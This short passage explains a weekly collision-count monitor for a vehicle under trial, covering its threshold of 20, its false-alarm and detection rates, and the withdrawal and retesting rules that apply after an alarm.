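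The weekly limit of 20 collisions is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Judging by the trial counts, the collision rate in use is probably about 11 per cent, at which a false alarm would occur about once in three years. If the rate rose to 30 per cent, the monitor would have a 99 per cent chance of detecting it in a single week. At exactly 20 per cent, it would raise an alarm in just over half of all weeks. After a withdrawal, the vehicle stays out of service until the operator has found the cause. If the fix changes the controller, the sensor, the speed or the posts, the developers must repeat the trials before the vehicle returns.
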